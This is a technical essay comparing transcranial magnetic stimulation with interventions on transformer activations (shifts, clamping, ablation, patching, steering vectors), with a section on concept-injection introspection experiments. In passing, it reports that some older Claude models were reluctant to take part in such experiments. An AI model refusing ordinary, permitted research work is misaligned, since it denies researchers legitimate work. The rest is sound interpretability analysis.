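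A transformer converts each token into a vector before the first layer, and adding to this vector is a borderline case. The text stays the same, but every layer processes the result as it would a different word, so it makes more sense to class this as a change of input.

### Adding to a variable, setting it or changing its rule

The theory of causation offers a precise way to say what "adds to ongoing activity" means. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its causes. An intervention rewrites one or more equations and leaves the others alone. An artificial network is already a set of equations of this kind. If a variable normally follows $x = f(\text{causes})$, there are four ways to intervene:

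- A **shift intervention** adds to the variable: $x = f(\text{causes}) + d$.
- A **hard setting** fixes it: $x = c$. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes it as $do(x = c)$.
- A **mechanism change** gives it a new rule: $x = g(\text{causes})$.
- A **change of outside input** keeps $f$ and replaces a quantity $u$ that enters the system from outside with $u'$.

Eberhardt and Scheines use income to illustrate the difference between a shift and a hard setting. Assigning people's incomes at random makes income independent of education and family background, whereas giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year leaves those influences in place. *PerturbPFN* (2026), which models the effects of drugs, makes the same distinction and represents its interventions as shifts.

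A single artificial unit shows why one observation is not enough to tell these interventions apart. Suppose the unit has weights 0.5 and −1, as in the earlier example:

| Intervention | Output for inputs 4 and 1 | Output for inputs 6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Shift by 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard setting to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First weight raised to 0.75 | 2 | 3.5 |

For inputs 4 and 1, all three interventions raise the output from 1 to 2. But when the first input rises to 6, the shifted unit's output rises by 1, just as it would have without the intervention. The fixed unit's output stays at 2, and the output of the unit with the new weight rises by more than 1. We can therefore test whether an edit adds to ongoing activity by checking whether the variable still responds to its causes as it did before.

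The categories overlap. Tian and Pearl (2001), in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, define a mechanism change as one that alters the parameters for how one variable depends on its causes and leaves every other variable's parameters unchanged. They note that fixing a variable's value is a special case. A shift also fits the definition, since $g$ could be $f + d$. The term "mechanism change" is therefore more useful if reserved for edits that alter how strongly a variable reacts to its causes. Changing the input also falls into two categories, because it is a hard setting of a variable at the network's edge.

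Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this theory to interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. They add a category for edits that transform the old rule, which includes shifts because $f + d$ still contains $f$. One way to tell a hard setting from a shift is to apply two in a row. Setting a variable to 3 and then to 5 leaves it at 5, while shifts of 3 and 5 add up to a shift of 8.

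The choice between a shift and a hard setting also affects how a disturbance spreads. In a linear network, where the state satisfies $x = Bx + \varepsilon$ for a matrix of connection strengths $B$ and outside influences $\varepsilon$, a lasting shift $\xi$ changes the state by

$$\Delta x = (I - B)^{-1}\xi.$$

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), on what loan applicants can do to improve their chances, explains why this formula generally does not apply to hard settings. The response to a shift is calculated with the original matrix, so it describes the intact system. A hard setting removes the connections into the fixed variables, so the response to it must be calculated with a new matrix and describes the system without those connections.

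Suppose, for example, that two units in a loop each pass half their activity to the other at every step. If an experimenter adds 1 to the first unit once, the second rises by 0.5 a step later, the first by 0.25 a step after that, and so on, with each change half as large as the last. If the experimenter instead holds the first unit at 1 above its usual value, the second stays 0.5 higher, but the activity it sends back doesn't change the first unit, whose value is fixed.

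A similar loss occurs when researchers use interventions to discover unknown wiring. If A and B both influence C, fixing C hides those influences. Eberhardt and Scheines show that when researchers can intervene on several variables at once, finding the causal structure of $N$ variables may take up to $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments with hard settings, but only one with shifts. However, shifts leave correlations from hidden common causes in place and require more statistical tests. These drawbacks matter much less in an artificial network, where subtracting an unperturbed run removes everything that the edit did not cause.

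Shifts have a more complicated effect in real networks than in the linear example. According to *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025), a shift moves the rest of a system by a fixed amount if the equations are linear, but not in general. Artificial units with a threshold are not linear, so the same $d$ can have a large effect on one occasion and none on another. This supports using shifts to imitate TMS, since the brain's response also depends on what it was doing when the pulse arrived.

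### No chosen content

A TMS operator cannot write a particular pattern into the neurons. For an equivalent edit to an artificial network, the experimenter could choose the site and values before looking at the network's activity, except to decide how large the edit should be. A random vector meets this criterion, unlike a vector calculated to make a model more polite or an activation copied from another run.

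A random vector is only approximately neutral, because it will overlap slightly with directions that carry meaning in the network. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the typical overlap between a random direction and any particular direction is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6% for a stream of 4,096 numbers. A large enough random vector could still activate something specific by accident, as a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex makes a finger twitch.

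The site of a perturbation can carry content even if its values do not. Mehrer and colleagues used a generic current but picked the electrodes for their predicted effect on the monkeys' choices. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a site for its position in the network rather than for what it represents.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) show in *Copying Before Suppression* how to check whether content matters. They studied how language models complete sentences that mention Mary and John and end with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Early in training, the models temporarily prefer the repeated name.

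In a model with 160 million parameters, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second "John" across several layers. In one version, the replacement came from a sentence with a different name in that place. In the other, it was a random vector of the same length as the original. They measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one:

| Stage of training | Before the edit | Change with another sentence's activations | Change with random vectors |
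|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.753 | +0.953 | +0.920 |
| Finished | +3.790 | −4.123 | −4.126 |

The imported name made almost no difference. Nearly all of the effect came from losing the activity it replaced, and that loss helped the model early in training and harmed it later. The comparison is a good control for any edit with chosen content. But a random edit can still be a poor copy of TMS, because even the random version replaced the network's activity instead of adding to it.

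### Perturbation in integrated information theory

It would be natural to look for the right perturbation in integrated information theory (IIT), since PCI grew out of it. IIT also relies on perturbations, but they are not shifts. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, set out version 3.0 of the theory, in which the calculation involves three interventions:

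1. Choose a set of units and hold everything outside it at its actual value. This is a hard setting.
2. Put the chosen units into every possible state in turn and record what follows. This is also a hard setting. It yields a table of the probability that each state leads to each other state.
3. Divide the units into parts by replacing the connections between them with noise, and see how much difference this makes. This is a mechanism change, because the receiving units no longer respond to some of their causes.

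The current version, IIT 4.0, keeps the same approach. Barrett and colleagues explain that it treats all states as equally likely beforehand, no matter how rarely the system would visit them. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* restates the IIT 4.0 measure, and its calculation cuts each part's inputs, outputs or both.

If two on/off units copy each other at every step, setting them to each of their four possible states shows that 00 leads to 00, 01 to 10, 10 to 01, and 11 to 11. When a coin toss replaces the connection from the first unit to the second, 10 leads to 01 only half the time and to 00 otherwise. The theory measures integration by losses of this kind, under whichever division makes the least difference.

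Setting the units to every possible state in turn meets three of the five criteria. It is direct, it can be transient because each setting needs to last only one step, and it involves no chosen content because no state is left out. But it is not local, since it changes the whole set of units, and it replaces their activity.

It is also impossible to carry out on any large system, because 100 on/off units have about $10^{30}$ states. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have so far computed only proxies for IIT's measures, not approximations to them. A TMS pulse pushes the brain from its current state to a nearby one, so it covers only a tiny part of IIT's table. Someone building an artificial version of PCI therefore has to decide whether to imitate the theory or the clinical test, and imitating the test means using a shift.

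### Hard cases

Some common edits are hard to classify. Researchers often steer a language model by adding the same vector to the residual stream at every token. This edit is sustained, even though each addition lasts for only one step, because the experimenter never withdraws it. It gives the same result as permanently changing the layer's bias, a stored constant that the layer adds whatever its input is. At the hundredth token, the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs combines the effect of the latest addition with the lingering effects of the 99 earlier ones, and the comparison cannot separate them. Adding the vector at a single token avoids this mixing.

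A clamp that lasts for only one step is transient, and in a single run it is equivalent to adding to the activation. If a unit's activation is 1 and the experimenter sets it to 2, the result is identical to adding 1. Clamping and adding differ when the experimenter repeats the procedure from other starting states. Setting the activation to 2 would add only 0.1 to a unit at 1.9 and subtract 3 from a unit at 5, whereas a TMS operator delivers the same field every time. An average over many clamped runs would therefore combine pushes of different sizes and directions. The experimenter could choose a new value each time so that the push is always 1, but the clamp would then be equivalent to a shift.

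Whether an edit along a direction counts as local depends on the coordinate system. Adding a vector of length 1 spread evenly over a stream of 4,096 numbers changes every one of them by about 0.016. In a rotated coordinate system with an axis along the vector, the same edit changes only one variable.

Geiger and colleagues accept variables of this kind because networks often spread a concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Their framework allows any one-to-one redescription of the activations, as long as the new variables can be set independently. They compare this to treating the digits of a number as variables, so that changing one digit alters the number but sets only one variable.

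The freedom to rotate the coordinates is useful for finding concepts in a network, but it would make "local" meaningless here, because some rotation will place any given vector along a single axis. The experimenter therefore has to fix the coordinates before choosing the edit. In the residual stream there is little reason to favour the individual numbers, since each layer reads weighted mixtures of them. It seems best to treat the whole vector at one layer and one token as the smallest location, which makes any direction within it equally local. In a topographic network, where each unit has its own position, an edit spread over thousands of units would not be local.

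An experimenter who adds a vector at one token also changes the keys and values that the layers above calculate and store for that token, and every later token can read them. The effect can be substantial. In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name, and only in selected attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention. In the four models they tested, all early in training, this raised the right name's lead over its rivals at the end of the sentence by 0.21 to 0.97.

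Under the definition above, such a trace counts as response and the edit is still transient, because the network computed the altered keys and values using its ordinary rules. Some software does not store keys and values and instead recalculates every earlier token on each pass, so the experimenter must reapply the edit on every pass to get the same numbers. "Once" should therefore mean at one place in the text, however many times the code runs. The trace also does not fade the way a brain's response to a pulse does. Stored keys and values stay unchanged for as long as the model keeps that part of the text, so the experimenter has to decide when to stop recording.

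A pulse in a feedforward network can meet all five criteria and still produce a response that reveals little about time. Heinze-Deml and colleagues describe how a linear system with loops settles only if its spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step in the long run, and it is 0.5 for the two units that pass on half their activity. In a network without loops it is always 0, so a disturbance disappears once it has passed through the last layer. In a ten-layer network in which each layer feeds only the next, a pulse in layer 4 can affect only the six layers after it, whatever the network is doing.

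IIT assigns no consciousness to a purely feedforward system, because cutting all connections from later units back to earlier ones changes nothing when there are none. Oizumi and colleagues argue that such a system could behave identically to a conscious one. A complexity score calculated from its response to an edit could still be well above zero, since its layers might react in very different ways. The criteria can therefore show whether an edit resembles a magnetic pulse, but not whether the response to it indicates anything about consciousness.

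### The operations compared

Researchers' names for these operations do not always match the formulas. Geiger and colleagues list adding random noise as a common form of ablation, although its formula is a shift. They also note that some papers use "activation patching" for ablations or for arbitrary transformations. The table below classifies each operation, in its usual form, by what it does to the equation. Transience depends only on the experimenter's schedule, so even a weight edit could count as transient if it lasted for a single step. Whether an operation adds or replaces depends on its formula, so changing the schedule does not affect it.

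| Operation | Type | Local | Transient | Direct | Adds to activity | No chosen content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMS pulse, for comparison | Roughly a shift | Yes: one patch of cortex | Yes: a millisecond at most | Mostly: there is also a click and a tap | Roughly: the amount varies with ongoing activity | Yes: the operator sets only the field |
| Injecting a random vector at one token | Shift | Yes: one layer and token | Yes: one step | Yes: same input | Yes: usual causes still act | Yes: drawn without looking at activity |
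| Injecting a steering vector at every token | Lasting shift | Partly: one layer, but all tokens | No: never withdrawn | Yes: same input | Yes: usual causes still act | No: the vector represents a concept |
| Clamping units | Hard setting | Yes, if the units are few and close | No: held for many steps | Yes: same input | No: usual causes have no effect | Depends on the value |
| Ablating a part to zero or its average | Hard setting | Yes: one part | No: normally lasts the whole run | Yes: same input | No: removes activity | Mostly: the value is not specific to one input |
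| Patching an activation at one token | Hard setting | Yes: one layer and token | Yes: one step | Yes: same input | No: replaces activity | No: copied from a chosen run |
| Weight jitter | Mechanism change | Only if confined to a few nearby weights | No: lasts until someone restores the weights | Yes: same input | No: alters the reaction to causes | Yes: random |
| Setting every state (IIT) | Hard setting | No: the whole set of units | Yes: one step per state | Yes: bypasses the input | No: replaces activity | Yes: covers all states |
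| Replacing connections with noise (IIT) | Mechanism change | No: all connections between parts in one or both directions | No: stays in place for the whole comparison | Yes: acts on connections | No: removes some causes | Yes: random |
| Changing one word of the input | Outside input | Only at the input: one token | Yes: later words stay the same | No: travels through the input | No: one word replaces another | No: words have meanings |

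## Adding a vector or noise to activations

Injecting a random vector at one layer and one token meets all five criteria for a pulse, but this description doesn't specify the vector's length or where its values should come from. Weak injections barely affect a transformer's later layers, very strong ones overwhelm its existing activity, and two vectors of the same length can evoke responses of very different sizes.

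### How to inject a vector

An injection takes five steps:

1. Choose a layer and one or more token positions.
2. Choose a direction, which is a vector of length 1.
3. Choose a strength, and multiply the direction by it.
4. Run the network, add the scaled vector to the residual stream at the chosen place, and let the later layers and tokens respond by their usual rules.
5. Run the network again without the vector, with the same input and the same random numbers for picking words, and subtract this run from the first.

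Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, write the fourth step as

$$h_t^{(L)} \leftarrow h_t^{(L)} + \alpha\, r_L\, \hat v.$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $L$, $\hat v$ is the direction, and $r_L$ is the median length (or norm) of the stream's vectors at that layer, taken over the tokens of nine ordinary sentences. The strength $\alpha$ is therefore relative to the network's own activity. For example, if the stream's vectors have 4,096 numbers and a median length of 64, the numbers have a typical size of 1. Adding a random vector then changes each number by about 0.1 at strength 0.1, and by about 4 at strength 4.

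*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) instead multiplies a vector of length 1 by a coefficient, so a coefficient of 6 adds a vector of length 6 however large the stream is. Because papers scale vectors differently, the strengths they report are often not comparable.

The subtraction in the last step is not quite exact, because computers round their results and the rounding can depend on what else the processor is doing. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites work in which such differences made a language model's outputs diverge without any perturbation. Rubin and colleagues could not always reproduce their saved activations to within their chosen tolerance.

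The experimenter can check for this with a sham run, which repeats the whole procedure with the perturbation strength set to zero. Any difference left after the usual subtraction is numerical error, and the evoked response has to exceed it. This is a better sham than TMS researchers have, because it matches the real procedure in everything except the perturbation.

### What calculus predicts for a small push

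For a very small push, one can calculate the response from the layers themselves. If layer $k$ adds $f_k(x)$ to the stream and the experimenter adds $d$ at layer $L$, the difference between the two runs at a later layer $m$ is approximately

$$\delta_m \approx J_m\,J_{m-1}\cdots J_{L+1}\,d, \qquad J_k = I + \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}.$$

$J_k$ is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. The identity matrix $I$ represents the copy of the push that the residual stream carries forward. To include the effects on later tokens, $x$ must contain every token's stream, one after another.

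Suppose the residual stream were a single number and each layer responded to a perturbation by adding a tenth of the perturbation it received, with the opposite sign. Every $J_k$ would be 0.9, and after ten layers the perturbation would have shrunk to 35% of its original size. If the layers did not respond, it would stay at 100%. A shrinking perturbation is therefore evidence of a response, because only a layer writing something opposite to a vector in the residual stream can cancel it.

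Researchers often summarise this growth or shrinkage as a Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth factor per layer. It is positive if disturbances grow and negative if they shrink. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured these exponents in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. Training made individual layers more sensitive, but consecutive layers became less aligned in the directions they stretched, so the full forward pass stretched disturbances only moderately. The experiment used two small models and contexts of 16 tokens.

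*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found that training creates a bottleneck in three much larger models, which concentrates disturbances in a small fraction of the stream's effective dimensions. The responses to different random vectors may therefore become more similar as they pass through the layers. The choice of vector would then matter less, though nobody seems to have tested this for a complexity score.

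Jaca and colleagues studied the parts of a layer separately. Attention and the ordinary units made small disturbances grow, while normalisation (a rescaling step) and the residual connection counteracted that growth.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses an interpretability tool that averages the Jacobian over tokens and uses the result to translate activations into words. This average would be less suitable than the unaveraged Jacobian for imitating TMS, because it doesn't depend on what the network was doing when it was perturbed.

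### Why small pushes often do nothing

The Jacobian formula holds only while the response stays proportional to the perturbation, and in a trained transformer that range can be small. Activations in later layers often hardly change until the perturbation reaches a certain size, and then change abruptly. Researchers call the flat part of this response an activation plateau.

Plateaus were first described in 2024, in work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* reports the effects of pushing activations in random directions. Activations from real text showed a plateau, whereas the effect on randomly generated activations rose immediately. The plateau is thus a property of the states a network reaches in ordinary use. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that plateaus emerge during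 training and become more sharply defined in larger models.

*Activation plateaus*, from 2025, traced the origin of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. It took pairs of texts that differed only in their last word and gradually moved the early activations from one text's values to the other's. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Freezing the output of the ordinary units removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation. But the experiment used one fairly old model, and some pairs of texts produced no plateau.

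These results seem slightly at odds with the finding by Jaca and colleagues that the ordinary units expand disturbances. The findings probably differ because sensitivity varies from place to place. In GPT-2 Large, the Jacobians of these units were small on the plateaus and peaked sharply at the boundary.

A push that stays on the plateau is comparable to a TMS pulse well below the motor threshold, which had very little effect on the macaque neurons studied by Romero and colleagues. Neither result shows that the system cannot respond. To test whether it can, researchers can repeat the injection at many strengths and plot the size of the response against strength, which gives a dose–response curve. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) increased the length of its vectors from 0 to 101, where the average distance between two real activations was about 82. This range included pushes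 too weak to matter and pushes larger than the average difference between ordinary states.

### Noise, a fixed random vector or a meaningful one

**Isotropic noise** consists of independent random numbers that favour no direction and are redrawn on every trial. It encodes no particular content, and the result cannot depend on one unlucky draw. Averaging over trials, as in PCI, would cancel most of the response. But fresh noise is still usable if the experimenter scores each trial separately, because comparison with the unperturbed run makes averaging unnecessary.

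**A fixed random vector**, drawn once and reused, carries no message either and evokes a repeatable response. However, a single draw might be unrepresentative. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the most responsive directions tested affected the output up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive. That set included meaningful directions. Purely random ones probably differ much less in their effects, because each is a mixture of a great many others. It still makes sense to use several fixed vectors, as the PCI experiments used several stimulation sites.

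**A meaningful vector** represents a concept. Researchers usually compute one by recording activations for two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences, and subtracting one set's average from the other's. *Finding features in transformers* compared such vectors with random ones in three models and found that the meaningful vectors got past the plateau at much smaller sizes. In one model, Qwen 3, turning the activation about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

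The best argument for using a meaningful vector is that it gets a response without a large perturbation. However, the experimenter supplies the content of a Mandarin vector, so some of the response will consist of the network processing Mandarin. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can also produce content, by making a person see a flash of light, but that content comes from the cortex, because the operator chooses the place to stimulate but not the pattern of activity.

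Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether networks treat meaningful directions as special or are merely sensitive to them. They pushed activations towards mixtures of two directions at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. If only the size of the push mattered, an even mixture of two equally effective directions would break the plateau at the same size as either one alone. They described departures from this with an exponent $p$, which equals 2 when mixtures are as effective as single directions. In the main model, Gemma 2, $p$ averaged 2.42 for meaningful directions and 2.03 for random ones. It also exceeded 2 for meaningful directions in five other models.

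The effect is consistent but small. By their formula, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a pure direction, or only about 6% larger for $p = 2.42$. They also note that plateaus could reflect general robustness rather than error correction in particular concepts.

One of their control conditions is a compromise between random and meaningful vectors. They took 30 pairs of unrelated texts, subtracted the activations within each pair, and averaged the differences. The resulting vector has no chosen theme, but it lies in directions along which the network's activity normally varies. This is arguably closer to TMS, which excites existing neurons through their axons and cannot create arbitrary patterns. However, the vector still carries some content because each difference comes from real texts.

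A fixed random vector seems the best default for a pulse with no message. The averaged differences are a useful second choice, particularly if the random vector works only at strengths that disrupt the network.

### How a disturbance fares in later layers

Hahami and colleagues followed injected concept vectors through Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, in a revised version of their paper titled *Detecting the Disturbance*. They compared the perturbed and unperturbed residual streams in three ways:

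- **Cosine similarity** measures whether the two streams point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- **The norm ratio** divides the length of the perturbed stream by the length of the unperturbed one.
- **The projection** measures how much of the difference between the two streams still lies along the injected vector.

The cosine similarity returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the projection decayed roughly exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively dampens disturbances.

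The cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because it also rises if the stream simply grows. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a perpendicular vector of length 5 is added. The cosine similarity falls to 0.89. If later layers then increase the stream's length to 50 without changing the injected vector, the similarity recovers to 0.995, even though nothing has cancelled that vector. The projection is better evidence, since growth alone would not reduce it. But it measures only the original direction, and the disturbance could have moved into other directions.

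Other results from the same model suggest that it did. Hahami and colleagues added a vector of length 6 at layer 2 to the tokens of one of five sentences, then checked which sentence had gained the most attention from the last token. In layer 3, it was the altered sentence every time for all 32 attention heads. Accuracy fell to an average of 37% in layers 20 to 31, above the 20% expected by chance.

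They also applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see when an answer to "which sentence?" formed. Accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. So the original perturbation faded while its effects kept developing, much as the first wave of activity at a TMS site dies away while activity spreads elsewhere.

Rubin and colleagues found traces that lasted much longer. They used OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model with public snapshots from throughout its training, and injected vectors four times the typical length into one of nine sentences. A simple classifier then tried to identify the sentence from the activations at the last token:

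| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A separate test used three untrained networks with random weights and vectors eight times the typical length. The classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. A lasting trace that spreads to distant tokens is therefore partly a product of the architecture, and does not show that the network has learned to use it.

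Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether an injected vector sets off activity that can continue without it. They added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, in two models and on four language tasks. When they subtracted it early, the task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where other vectors of the same size had also begun to affect the answer. They found no evidence that the injected vector quickly produced self-sustaining activity.

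A TMS pulse ends almost at once, whereas the residual stream carries an injected vector $d$ to the later layers. Adding $d$ at one layer and subtracting it at the next would imitate TMS more closely, because only the intervening layer's response to $d$ would remain. The results of Shih and colleagues suggest that the response to such a brief injection could be small.

The effect of a perturbation can fade across layers and still grow as the model generates text. Jaca and colleagues added random vectors of a fixed length to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, then let the model generate text. The runs diverged in sudden jumps, plausibly because a tiny change in the probabilities doesn't affect the text until it changes which word the model chooses.

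### How normalisation changes the push

In most transformers, attention and the MLP receive only a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the stream itself is unchanged. LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, subtracts the mean of a token's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation.

LayerNorm spreads a push on one number to every number in the normalised copy of that token's vector. For example, LayerNorm leaves a stream of four numbers, (1, −1, 1, −1), unchanged. If an experimenter adds 8 to the first number, the normalised copy becomes roughly (1.7, −0.7, −0.2, −0.7). The third number falls from 1 to −0.2 even though the experimenter changed only the first. This effect is much weaker in a stream of thousands of numbers unless the push is very large, but it is another reason to treat the whole vector at one token as the smallest location for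 a perturbation.

Normalisation can also completely hide an injected vector from the model's layers. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that LayerNorm removes any constant added to all of a token's activations, while the residual stream can carry that constant forward indefinitely. Comparing runs with and without the injection would then show a large, lasting difference to which no layer had responded. Subtracting the vector's mean before injecting it can prevent this. Llama and some other models use a version of normalisation that does not subtract the mean, so they do not have this problem.

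Finally, since normalisation fixes the overall size, a strong push reduces the original activity. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the stream, so simple geometry gives the angle through which it turns the stream and the share of the original signal that survives:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Angle | Original signal after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% |
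| 4 | 76° | 24% |
| 8 | 83° | 12% |

At strength 4, the next layer's input is missing three quarters of the original signal. The formula still shifts the activations, but its effect approaches that of setting them to fixed values. A perturbation meant to add to ongoing activity needs a strength well below 1.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim control for changes in length by rotating the activation $a$ towards a direction $d$ through an angle $\theta$:

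$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. A rotation isn't strictly a shift, because it removes a little of the original and depends on the activation's current value. The difference is negligible at small angles, and they obtained similar results with ordinary addition.

### Large vectors and unnatural states

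Strong injections can also push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the result in Anthropic's Claude models "brain damage". When a concept was injected strongly, the model became consumed by it or failed to address the question, and at still higher strengths it often produced garbled text. A complexity score from such a run would reflect this breakdown.

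However, a model can produce coherent output from an unnatural state. Shih and colleagues steered two models with vectors built from examples of a task, which was putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen and translating English into Spanish for Llama. The prompts contained scrambled examples, and the researchers measured how far the vector restored the right answer. For comparison, they ran the same prompt with correct examples and measured how much the activation at the steered layer changed. They also copied the activations from the correct prompt into the last token at that layer and all later layers, and scored the resulting improvement as 1.

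| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Vector's length, as a multiple of the natural change | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Effect when shortened to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Effect of other meaningful vectors at full length | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 (includes random) |
| Effect of a random vector at full length | 0.18 | |

The vectors produced the right answer by pushing the network's activations dozens of times further than the correct examples did. Copying the natural activation at that one layer had almost no effect. So a vector can steer an answer without recreating the state in which the network would normally produce it. This result comes from one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose both because steering worked well there.

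The last two rows also show why a random vector of the same length is a necessary control but not a sufficient one. In Qwen, the task's own vector did far better than the random one, but other meaningful vectors did slightly better still. A comparison with the random vector alone might have suggested that the effect of the task's vector depended on its meaning. In Llama, only the task's own vector helped.

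Small pushes can be effective. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve puzzles by writing down each intermediate state. They then changed how the model represented one of those states, without changing the written text. The next step followed the altered state in 80% of cases for one type of puzzle and 91% for the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of equal complexity. The edit worked because it changed a variable that the network used in its next calculation. A random vector is unlikely to do this, so a network that responds weakly to one may still be sensitive to other small changes.

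### Asking the network what it noticed

When a pulse to the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light, researchers learn about it by asking the person. Concept injection is the artificial counterpart. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, injected a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry", and asked whether they detected anything.

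Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Random vectors had to be longer to be noticed, matching the length of a concept vector at strength 8, whereas concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 to 4. The model noticed only 9 of 100 random vectors.

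Lindsey began the injection just before the question and continued it throughout the answer, so it was a lasting shift rather than a pulse.

A model could also pass this test because the vector makes it more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Hahami and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and found that the injection made the model more likely to say yes in general, which could fully explain its apparent detections. They had earlier matched Lindsey's 20% with this model, but only in the best of many configurations; the average over all of them was 3.3%.

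A question that cannot be answered with "yes" is a better test. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama which of ten sentences they had altered, and it did far better than chance, but only when the injection came in the first few layers. Rubin and colleagues' classifier, however, can easily identify the altered sentence from the activations, so Llama could answer correctly without any broad ability to inspect its internal states.

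*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is unusual. The researchers added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed Lindsey's original test, often reported this as an injected thought. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two interventions apart. The researchers conclude that the models may be responding to unusual states of any kind.

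Noticing the disturbance and naming the concept appear to be separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models can detect an anomaly and then make up what it was about. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that detection does not depend on which concept was injected. It also includes a third-person control, in which a model reads a transcript of the conversation and judges whether the model in it received an injection, to show how much can be guessed from the text alone.

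The reports most relevant to TMS concern perturbations with no content. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gave models a sentence and asked whether anyone had perturbed their activations. Without a perturbation, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. Yes answers became more common as the noise got stronger, reaching at least 95.9% in most models at the highest level. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, gave a similar curve that reached at least 66% in most models. Three of the models tested did less well. The smooth dose–response curve is good evidence that the noise caused the answers, but the curve would look the same if noise made models more likely to say yes to any question.

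All these experiments rely on the model's reports, and PCI was designed to avoid relying on a subject's reports. The model has to understand the question, be disposed to answer it and put the answer into words, and it learned how to talk about inner states from text written by people. Lindsey found that post-training strongly affected the results. Models without it often claimed to detect injections that had not happened and showed no net ability to detect real ones, and some older Claude models were reluctant to take part. A researcher can instead measure the evoked response by injecting the same vector and recording the activations, without asking the model anything.

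## Clamping, ablating and patching activations

An injection leaves the original activation in place underneath the added vector. Most of the methods that interpretability researchers use to trace causes inside a network overwrite it instead. These methods all follow the same instruction, $a \leftarrow v$: discard the activation $a$ that the network has just computed, write in the value $v$, and let the rest of the run proceed as usual. They differ in where $v$ comes from:

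- **Clamping** writes in a constant that the experimenter picks, normally at every step of the run.
- **Zero ablation** writes in 0.
- **Mean ablation** writes in the activation's average over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** writes in the value that the activation takes on some other input.
- **Activation patching** writes in the value from one particular run, usually on a prompt that differs from the current one in a single respect.

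Ablation and patching overlap. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the terms interchangeably, but notes that "ablation" usually suggests deleting something and "patching" suggests editing it.

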